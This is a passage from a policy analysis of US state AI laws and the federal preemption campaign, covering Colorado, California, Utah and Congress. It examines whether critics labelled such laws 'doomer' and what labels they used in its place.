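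Critics also called the law vague. It defines a "substantial factor" as anything an AI system generates that assists in a decision and could alter the outcome. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* argues that this definition might cover software that only filters out incomplete job applications. That example may be wrong, because the law exempts systems intended for "a narrow procedural task". But the law doesn't define that phrase, so a company deciding whether to spend money on compliance may not be able to tell whether its system is exempt.

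Polis's more basic objection, in his signing letter, was that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while SB 24-205 regulated results "regardless of intent". Ray, Argento and colleagues, lawyers at the employment firm Littler, add that he disliked holding both developer and deployer to a negligence standard. But software has no intentions, and an employer who buys it may not know how it scores people, so a law limited to deliberate discrimination would miss most of what can go wrong. Regulating results was not new either, since the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in employment cases in 1971.

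Sacks overstated the law's reach. He said on Fox that if a model creates a disparate impact "then that is illegal", and that developers could not foresee every use of their models. But the law covers only *unlawful* impact, and it requires reasonable care, not perfect results. Developers owe that care only for the uses they intend and contract for. The maker of the hiring program in the example could comply without adding a DEI layer, by testing the program, documenting the results and warning the employer about known problems.

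Sacks's argument is stronger for general-purpose models. xAI says in its complaint that recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and that mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. xAI's consumer terms forbid high-stakes automated decisions about people, but its business terms do not expressly forbid them. Such a company can't measure pass rates for every job at every customer. It might well decide that it is safest to train its model to be cautious about race and sex in every context, which is roughly what Sacks predicted. Accuracy and equal results can also conflict if something that predicts job performance is less common in one group.

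xAI's complaint cites the standard example of woke AI, Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew America's Founding Fathers and 1940s German soldiers as people of various ethnicities. SB 24-205's discrimination duties would not have applied to those pictures, because they were not used to make decisions such as who gets a job or a mortgage.

The best legal argument against the law may be about one of its exemptions. The definition of algorithmic discrimination excludes the use of AI solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI and the Justice Department argue that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Colorado was banning discrimination except where it approved of it. The exemption is narrower than the department's press release implies, because it covers widening the pool but not choosing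 among the people in it. Still, the state would have had to defend the exemption, and no court has ruled on whether it is constitutional.

Supporters thought the law was, if anything, too weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called it "a solid foundation". It liked the impact assessments because they make companies look for problems instead of waiting for a victim to come forward. It also wanted individuals to be able to sue, since no attorney general will have the staff to pursue every violation. The assessments are at least a partial answer to the suggestion that existing law was enough, because a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software scored the application is unlikely to bring a discrimination case.

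### From delay to replacement

Colorado politicians were trying to change the law long before the White House called it woke. In June 2024, less than a month after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez jointly promised to revise it. Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, the other main House sponsor, introduced a bill in spring 2025 that would have removed the duty of reasonable care. McDermott's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* reports that the state Senate rejected the bill on 5 May. In a special session that August, legislators managed only to postpone the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026.

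In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's. xAI challenged the Colorado law in court in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state's AI rules (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

On 27 April, three days after that intervention, a magistrate judge halted enforcement with the state's agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that, under the order, Colorado could not penalize violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) stresses that the halt was not a judgment on the merits. The parties expected the legislature to replace the law soon.

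Polis signed the replacement law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and covers only automated tools used in consequential decisions (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The remaining requirements are mostly about informing people. 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the law, lists notice before a decision, an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome, and a right to correct wrong data and to ask for "meaningful human review". Developers and deployers can still face claims under the state's ordinary discrimination laws, where they share liability according to fault.

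The repeal removed the duty that Sacks had called woke. This does not show that the insult caused the repeal, since Polis had wanted changes from the day he signed the law and the sponsors had offered to give up the same duty a year earlier. Rodriguez blamed lobbying, telling fellow legislators that the law could not withstand what technology companies were spending, according to Woodruff (2026), in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. The label persisted after the repeal. In July 2026, two months later, a Trump administration proposal against ideology in AI still named the old Colorado law, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

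SB 24-205 never took effect. Its replacement applies from 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in *A view from DC* on 20 November. The state held a hearing in October on the draft rules for implementing the replacement. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least another year to comply. Weiser's statement that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" did not reassure the Chamber. The privacy group EPIC and its allies asked for stronger rules.

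It is less clear whether the April halt also protects companies from the new law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October, but Weiser's office and the Chamber were both treating January as a real deadline. The lawsuit may not be over. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that xAI agreed to wait for the final rules, under SB 24-205 or its replacement, before filing its full request for an injunction.

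## Transparency and disclosure laws

Colorado's replacement law mostly requires companies to give people information, and other states have moved in the same direction. None of the chatbot laws that states passed in 2025 requires a risk assessment or an audit, according to MLex, a regulatory news service, and legislators increasingly prefer disclosure. "Transparency" covers at least four different duties, so these laws may be easier to connect with catastrophe than they seem.

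| Duty | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Maine's LD 1727 | A "clear and conspicuous" notice, if a reasonable consumer would take the software for a human |
| Disclosing training data | California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI post documentation about the data they trained it on |
| Marking AI-made output | California's SB 942 | Large providers put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems make, and offer a free tool for detecting them |
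| Publishing safety practices | California's SB 53 | Large developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then do what they published |

Only the duty to publish safety practices has much to do with catastrophe. The Maine law applies to any computer technology a business uses to deal with consumers, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, so it covers a shop's automated help line. A novelist might want training data disclosed so she can find out whether a company used her books. Marking AI-generated content helps people tell a real video from a fake one, and the EU AI Act imposes similar duties. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to recommend good practice for watermarking, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind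 executive order* (2026).

There is no documented case of anyone calling the Maine law, AB 2013 or SB 942 a doomer law, and no other label seems to have stuck to them. Few people oppose chatbot notices in particular. When Colorado legislators proposed scrapping most of their 2024 law, two of the proposals kept the duty to tell consumers they were dealing with AI. Companies have also found it more useful to shape chatbot bills than to insult them. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found bills in six states that closely resembled an Oregon law but added protections from liability for AI companies, and Google had intervened on at least three of them.

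### California's SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, published in From the New World, attacked it as a response to the fears of "unscientific Doomer billionaires." Here the word has its narrow sense of people who believe in human extinction.

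Eight Democrats in Congress also asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. According to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, they complained that it concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism", but whatever their motives, these opponents clearly distinguished fears of extinction from ordinary harms.

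Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, sets out the main duties. They apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Such a company must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it;
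- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the law requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. It doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet.

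The word "doomer" partly fits SB 53, which deals with AI that helps make biological or nuclear weapons, commits serious crimes without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control. The advocacy group Encode co-sponsored the bill, and its lawyer Nathan Calvin told The New Republic that California was the first American jurisdiction to say clearly that catastrophic risk from the most advanced models "is worth taking seriously".

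SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That would be terrible, but far short of extinction. The White House estimated that the NotPetya computer virus did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, so someone could support SB 53 because they expect a bad cyberattack and still think humanity will be fine.

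SB 53 also requires some ordinary disclosures that people can support without believing an AI catastrophe is likely. Every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold, must publish a new model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company.

### What opponents called it

At least one commentator used "doomer" against SB 53. AI Counsel, a lawyer's newsletter and podcast, responded to the signing with *California Wrecks AI for Everyone* (2025), which included the line "The ai Doomer State". The line referred to California as a whole, not a particular provision, and the complaints were mostly about endless compliance work and lawsuits. AI Counsel is a minor commentator, so this shows only that the usage exists.

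Sacks was a far more important critic, and he objected mainly to having 50 sets of state reporting rules. According to MeriTalk, he allowed on the *All-In* podcast that SB 53 wasn't bad by itself. He called the prospect of 50 sets of rules "very European-style", then said it might be worse than Europe, because the EU had at least tried to settle on one authority. "We're gonna have 50," he said. "They're gonna have one." The label "European-style" is rather odd here, since he thought Europe had tried to avoid the problem he was complaining about.

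R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, published while SB 53 was still a bill, uses "European-style" in a clearer sense, for detailed, top-down rules based on "hypothetical future problems". Under the heading "California's European-Style Approach", it discusses SB 53 together with AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in areas such as hiring. This substitute label easily covered both a catastrophe bill and an ordinary one because it describes a way of regulating without implying anything about what people fear.

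Sacks came closer to using "doomer" in October 2025, a month after Anthropic endorsed SB 53. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would suit it, and of being chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy". The remarks quoted there do not include "doomer", but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* later linked the accusation to another of his phrases, "doomer industrial complex". According to DLA Piper (2025), a leaked draft of the president's order against state AI laws called the risk behind SB 53 "purely speculative", but the final version left SB 53 out.

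### Utah's HB 286

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act in Utah. When he presented the bill, he told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) borrowed most of California's SB 53 and added child safety. The bill's "covered risks" are catastrophic risks, defined almost as in SB 53, and child safety risks. A child safety risk is a foreseeable danger that a chatbot will treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress.

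A large developer would have had to publish a public safety plan for catastrophes. If it ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use, it would also have had to publish a child protection plan. It would have had to follow its plans, publish summaries of its assessments and report safety incidents to the state. Fines went up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million would be 0.6% of annual revenue.

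A House committee approved HB 286 unanimously, according to Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026). On 12 February, after the vote, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs declared itself "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". That sentence is the whole body of the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), and the office gave no reason and used no label. Officials had also been pressing Fiefia privately to drop the bill, and a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

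Michael McKell, the Republican who sponsored the bill in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns but didn't explain them when asked, KUER (2026) reported. A White House official told NPR on background that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The official did not address the memo.

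The House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside during the floor debate, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). On 6 March, the House filed it with the bills that had not passed. That week, 50 Republican state legislators wrote to President Trump to object to pressure on Utah and other states, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported. Utah legislators advanced bills on chatbots and deepfakes in the same session, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*.

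It would have been hard to call HB 286 "woke." Compact pointed out that the bill came from two Republicans and did not try to put progressive politics into AI models. Hostile writers criticized the bill's supporters instead. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* traced the careers and donors of Encode and the Secure AI Project, the two groups that had campaigned for the bill, but didn't call anybody a doomer.

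The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* was much harsher, calling the child safety language "window dressing" for an agenda funded by effective altruists. The closest it comes to "doomer" is "AI Doomsayers", in the headline of a linked article about a different campaign.

The Dossier had a point about the bill's design. HB 286's duties applied only to very large developers, so it would not have covered a small company selling companion chatbots, however many teenagers used them. A bill concerned solely with children would probably have set a different threshold. Still, the child protection plan was a real duty, with its own incident reports and fines, and it would have applied to ChatGPT, the product in the case Fiefia described.

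### Whether mixed bills spread the word

The word "doomer" may spread from extinction to ordinary disclosure through bills that cover both. An opponent might call such a bill a doomer project because of its catastrophe provisions. People might then apply the label to the whole bill, and eventually to a parent who only wanted its chatbot plan.

According to the summary of SB 53 in AI Counsel's post, companies must publish their safeguards against "bias/deepfakes/catastrophic risks". The statute requires safeguards against catastrophic risks but doesn't mention bias or deepfakes. Anyone relying on the summary would think that the "Doomer State" had passed a law on algorithmic bias, though the error looks careless rather than strategic.

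The Dossier instead accuses activists of using children to get a different agenda through a conservative legislature. This accusation depends on treating child safety and that agenda as separate. It can discredit a child safety rule without changing what "doomsayer" means. The Dossier also doesn't call the parents who testified doomsayers.

No case has turned up in which a mixed bill made the association familiar and someone then called a supporter of a plain notice or labelling law a doomer. The two recorded uses of the word were obscure or indirect, and more prominent critics preferred "European-style", "fear-mongering" and "ties to the Left". Mixed bills could lead critics to call supporters of plain transparency laws doomers, but so far they have mostly led to other insults.

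### The cost of complying

Opponents' practical objection is to the paperwork, especially when it differs from state to state. R Street cites an estimate that even a slight change to a privacy policy can cost a start-up $6,000 in legal fees, when a typical start-up has about $55,000 a month to spend. If each of the 50 states required one such change, the bill would be $300,000, or more than five months of spending. That is a worst case, since states enact few of the AI bills they consider. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that around 9% of the bills it tracked were enacted, and most of those dealt with matters such as government use of AI.

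The start-up argument against SB 53 is weak. About five to eight companies fall under the law's main duties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A smaller firm would have to disclose basic facts about its product only if it trained a frontier model, which costs tens of millions of dollars. R Street also complained that it was unclear who counted as a "large developer", but legislators amended the bill in September 2025, and the final law defines the term by computing power and revenue.

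A better objection came from a policy analyst at Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who wrote that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", as Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reported. Anthropic replied that the bill would only formalise what it and other developers already did. If so, complying should add little cost, but it is also unclear how much safer the law makes anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised the law as too weak, because it has no standards and no strong requirement that outsiders check what companies publish.

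Fiefia had taken steps to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* notes that HB 286 shared SB 53's revenue threshold and incident-reporting deadlines, and let the state accept equivalent federal reporting. Sacks had praised New York's governor for bringing her state's law closer to California's, which makes the hostility to Utah's bill harder to explain. Copying doesn't fully prevent a patchwork, though, because fifty attorneys general can interpret the same words differently and any legislature can amend its copy.

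The cost argument is stronger against disclosure laws than against laws about catastrophic risk, because California's training-data duty and Maine's chatbot notice aren't limited to giant companies. *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a guide from the law firm Orrick, tells chatbot operators to redesign their notices, audit their scripts, and review their vendor contracts and insurance, and it warns that states' requirements differ significantly. One prominent notice might satisfy most of them, but a small business still has to pay someone to check whether it does.

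## The campaign to override state AI laws

A company that objects to following different rules in different states can lobby each legislature or ask Congress to override the state laws. Since spring 2025, the technology industry's allies in Washington have concentrated on Congress.

Preemption could widen the use of the word "doomer" faster than any single bill, because a senator who only wants to keep a deepfake law has to vote the same way as one who fears extinction. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a text that would have stopped states, for ten years, from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as Lawfare quotes it. That wording covers safety rules for the most powerful models. On a natural reading, it also covers chatbot notices, many deepfake laws, and rules on software that screens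 job applicants or prices insurance.

Someone who wants to get rid of the state laws could then count them all together, describe the whole group by its most alarming members, and call anyone who defends it a doomer. That would extend the label to people defending a deepfake law, without anyone having to claim that the law is about catastrophe.

### From the moratorium to the Senate draft

The ten-year moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. Republicans were passing the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. A ban on state laws is not obviously a budget measure, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied it to federal money for broadband. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of the broadband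 money at risk, not just $500 million in new funding, according to the Texas Tribune (2025).

According to the Institute for Law & AI, as the vote approached, supporters renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and added exceptions, including one for "generally applicable" laws. The Senate still voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

That margin makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to fail, and he promised to try again. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, attributes the margin to the way drafters had forced the moratorium to fit the budget rules, rather than to near-unanimous dislike of the idea.

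That November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were "again shopping" the language around. Trump backed them on social media a day after the news broke. *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (Demand Progress, 2025) reported that more than 250 organizations urged Congress to refuse. The final defence bill left preemption out.

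Trump then signed an executive order in December. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order pressures states instead. According to Mollenkamp, reporting for CQ-Roll Call, it directs federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws are "onerous" and to limit those states' access to certain federal funds, again including broadband money. It also tells David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft recommendations for a federal law.

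Those recommendations appeared on 20 March 2026 as a four-page framework. Under the framework, Congress would "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and replace them with one "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. It didn't specify which laws. House Democrats introduced a bill to counteract federal moves against state AI laws, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii prepared a companion bill, according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’* (2026).

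Later proposals offered more in exchange for preemption. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development and required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called it a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The institute wanted Congress to reject the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

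Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as a national, risk-based framework developed as part of the larger plan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee the same day and had no later action by September.

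By September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating another bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so it was impossible to tell whether they meant to include laws on hiring as well as laws on frontier models.

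That draft makes it harder to justify calling opponents of preemption "doomers", because the federal bill addresses catastrophe, while a state legislator might oppose it to save a law on insurance.

Congress had not passed a general preemption of state AI laws by early December 2026. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that if Democrats retook the House in November, they would probably start from their own framework instead of Trahan's deal.

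### What "1,000 bills" counted

The campaign's favourite statistic comes from *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), published on 9 May, shortly before the House passed the moratorium. *1,000 AI Bills* says that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, or almost eight a day. The arithmetic is right, but the figure covers AI-related bills of every kind, including some federal ones.

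The total also includes bills that the two authors praise, such as proposals to study how governments use AI, to promote its use in public services, and to protect a "right to compute", which Montana enacted that April. They say that most of the state bills would regulate in some way, but they give no breakdown. A year earlier, when the total was still in the hundreds, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), who also favoured preemption, acknowledged in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that many of the bills were minor, such as those setting up a committee to oversee a state's own use of AI.

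The number changed as people repeated it. In September, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025) cited the May article for "more than 1,000" bills "already pending." Many legislatures had finished their sessions for the year by then, so some of the bills counted in May were no longer pending. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calculated an average of more than 20 bills per state across 45 states. But Thierer's testimony lists over 130 in New York and almost 50 in California, so the average is a poor guide to a typical state.

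In January 2026 Sacks spoke of laws instead of bills. "If we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states," he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, America could lose the AI race (Fortune (2026)). He was describing a hypothetical, as far fewer than 1,200 had passed. If 1,200 bills passed at the 9% rate that the Future of Privacy Forum found for 2025, about 108 would become law. This estimate is rough because the Forum tracked a narrower set of bills.

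There seems to be no published count of how many of the bills concerned catastrophic risk. Frazier and Thierer divide the bills they find most troubling into two groups. One would regulate frontier models on safety grounds, and for 2025 they name New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. California's SB 53 also belongs in this group. The other group concerns algorithmic discrimination, and they say "dozens of states" had floated such measures. If each of the four states with frontier proposals had five, which is probably generous, those 20 bills would be 2% of 1,000.

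John Quinn, a lawyer whose firm surveys state AI rules, said on his podcast that the most common subjects were employment decisions and deepfakes. People who cite the total number of rules as evidence that fear of extinction drives state policy are mostly counting rules about other subjects.

### Who actually said "doomer"

Unexpectedly, the clearest use of "doomer" is in a Fox News opinion piece that opposed a blanket override of state laws, written while the moratorium was before Congress. It argued that Congress should not throw out federalism "with the 'doomer' bathwater", and should instead target bills modelled on California's and Colorado's approach that "foist doomer AI standards on the rest of the nation".

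Colorado's law was about discrimination, so the writer is using "doomer" in the wide sense. This is an exception, since attacks on that law generally don't use the word. The example is imperfect because the writer names the two states together and may have been thinking mainly of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risks. The word also describes standards rather than a person, so there is no one whose views on extinction we could check. And the writer uses "doomer" to separate state laws worth stopping from those worth keeping, whereas under the mechanism described above, the word would cover them all.

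Sacks is the official most closely associated with the word "doomer." Platformer mentions his phrase "doomer industrial complex" alongside the administration's lobbying against state regulation, but the journalist made that connection. Sacks aimed the phrase at a supposed network of donors and companies, so it doesn't count as a use against someone defending a hiring or deepfake law.

Investors and lobbyists provide fewer examples of the word than one might expect. Leading the Future is a political spending group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. When it started in August 2025, its leaders warned of a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and to "erect a patchwork of regulation". They were accusing their opponents of being "decels" without using the word. Fortune (2025) mentions "AI doomers" in the same story, but the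 term is the reporter's and appears only in a sentence about what Sacks has criticized, not in a quotation from Leading the Future.

An interview on the legal podcast Law, disrupted is the closest example of this mechanism, though nobody in it says "doomer". Quinn asked Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner who had just left his job as a White House AI adviser, what the administration thought of state rules on hiring and deepfakes. Krishnan turned the question back on Quinn, then called the patchwork "a terrible place to be" and cited SB 1047 as an example of a bad state law. He said it would have exposed chief executives to personal criminal liability and in effect made open-source models illegal. The final version of SB 1047 relied on civil suits, and it had nothing to do with hiring. Krishnan later mentioned impersonation as something the administration wanted to protect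 people from, but he never gave a view on hiring rules.

Earlier in the interview, Krishnan said the Biden administration had "purely focused on existential risks". Biden's main executive order on AI also had sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. Krishnan was speaking off the cuff and may not have meant "purely" literally. Still, a listener who believed him would conclude that rules about discrimination had come from people worried about extinction.

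Other supporters of preemption reached for substitute labels:

- Vice President JD Vance said that "progressive" states should not control AI's future, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025).
- Thierer warned Congress about "European-style" rules, at a hearing whose title asked whether America wanted a national strategy or "Californication".
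- The James Madison Institute said that state officials who opposed preemption were "protecting turf".
- Sacks told Benioff he feared a "fit of pessimism". This is nearest in meaning to "doomer", but he was talking about over-regulation in general, including a proposal to halt data centre construction.

No case has turned up in which an official, investor or lobbyist called a named opponent of preemption a doomer for wanting to keep an ordinary state law. A few may well exist in posts and podcasts, which are hard to search. But if the insult had been a standard part of the campaign, it should also appear in testimony, press statements and long interviews, where the people who use it preferred other words.

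### Opponents who don't fit the word

"Doomer" would have been an awkward insult for the coalition against the moratorium. According to the Texas Tribune, Republican senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the resistance within their party. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* adds dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general, the House Freedom Caucus, and the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

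Their reasons were mostly local and concrete. Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Tennessee, her state and the home of the country music business, had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of singers' voices. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the moratorium would undo a child protection law the legislature had just passed. Texas lawmakers would not meet in regular session again for two years, so they could not have repaired the law quickly.

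Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter, quoted in the Fox News piece, defending "carefully tailored laws targeting specific harms". A coalition of more than 130 organizations, including children's safety groups, rejected even the softened moratorium that Blackburn briefly negotiated with Cruz, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Tech Times lists labour unions and consumer advocates among the opponents of the June 2026 draft. That month, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to drop the draft's preemption clause.

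Some opponents of overriding state AI laws fit, or may fit, the narrow sense of "doomer". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, attacked the White House framework in *Statement* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of things going really badly at 25%, called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Hawley is harder to classify because he later co-sponsored a bill to test advanced AI for risks including loss of human control.

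The coalition was mixed, so a label applied to some members could spread to the rest. If someone called Paxton or the attorneys general doomers for defending a child protection law, the narrow sense of the word would hardly explain it, unless those officials also expected a catastrophe.

### The exemption for child safety

Supporters of preemption also left some state laws alone. Trump's December order told Sacks and Kratsios not to recommend overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, and Sacks said at the signing that the administration would not push back against those. The order made similar exceptions for most data centre rules and for states' own use of AI. Krishnan describes the policy as the "four Cs": creators, communities, children and censorship. The administration wanted to give people protections or rights in each area, for example against imitations of a singer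 or a chatbot that gives a child harmful advice.

The exemption is relevant to Sartori's warning about words with no opposite, because it suggests that Sacks didn't regard everybody who wanted an AI rule as a doomer. It covers a whole class of rules that rest on fear of what chatbots do to teenagers, so he seems to have thought that some worries about AI were reasonable. But the evidence is indirect, because he could leave a law in place and still insult its supporters. He also had a clear political motive, since he needed the votes of Republicans who cared about children's safety.

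The exemption also did not protect every bill that mentioned children. Two months after the order, the White House opposed Utah's HB 286, which combined child protection plans with rules on catastrophic risk.

Blackburn's later demands are better evidence of what the dispute was about. Axios reported that by June 2026 she was leading talks with the White House on a package that would override some state AI laws. In return she wanted age verification, the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with deepfakes. These demands match the complaints she had made a year earlier about children and creators, and she would presumably have asked for something else if her real objection had been the risk of extinction.

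### The case for one national standard

Frazier and Thierer's argument starts with the Constitution's commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states, and doesn't depend on calling anyone a doomer. A company releases one model to the whole country, so a strict rule in California or New York applies nationwide in practice. Thierer uses this point to answer people who defend state laws as experiments that other states can watch, as they often do. He says the experiment fails if the largest state's rule binds companies everywhere, because no state can then try a lighter one.

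They add that bills in different states use terms such as "high risk", "substantial factor" and "deployer", and may define them differently. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in May 2025, would have required a yearly inspection by an outside auditor. If several states passed versions of it, a laboratory might need several auditors, each applying different measures to the same model. Large companies can pay for this more easily than small ones. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, made the same complaint about a patchwork of state laws when he signed Colorado's, and Thierer also quotes the Democratic governors of Connecticut and New York.

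Congress has paused regulation before. In 1998 it temporarily barred states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and electronic commerce, and it later made the ban permanent. A 2004 law postponed some federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight, but it is a weaker precedent for pausing state AI laws because it restricted federal regulators rather than states.

Thierer wants federal bodies to oversee frontier models, partly because those bodies have technical staff and classified information that states lack. States could still punish harmful uses under their general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection, and they would keep control of AI in policing, schools and elections. They would lose the power to regulate frontier models and to demand audits or impact assessments in advance.

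The argument for national rules is strong for frontier models, which are the same everywhere and whose worst accidents would cross state borders. It is weaker for a rule about hiring in New York City, where the applicants, the jobs and usually the employers are local. The argument is therefore more persuasive for laws about catastrophe, which "doomer" fits best, than for ordinary ones.

### The federalist reply

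Opponents' first objection to the moratorium was that it would have removed state rules without supplying a federal one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed earlier preemption fights and concluded that Congress doesn't typically override state law without a replacement, and that differences among state laws alone usually don't justify an override. Successful preemption laws have tended to be bipartisan and to pass when an industry fears the growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. The June and September 2026 proposals are closer to that pattern than the 2025 moratorium was.

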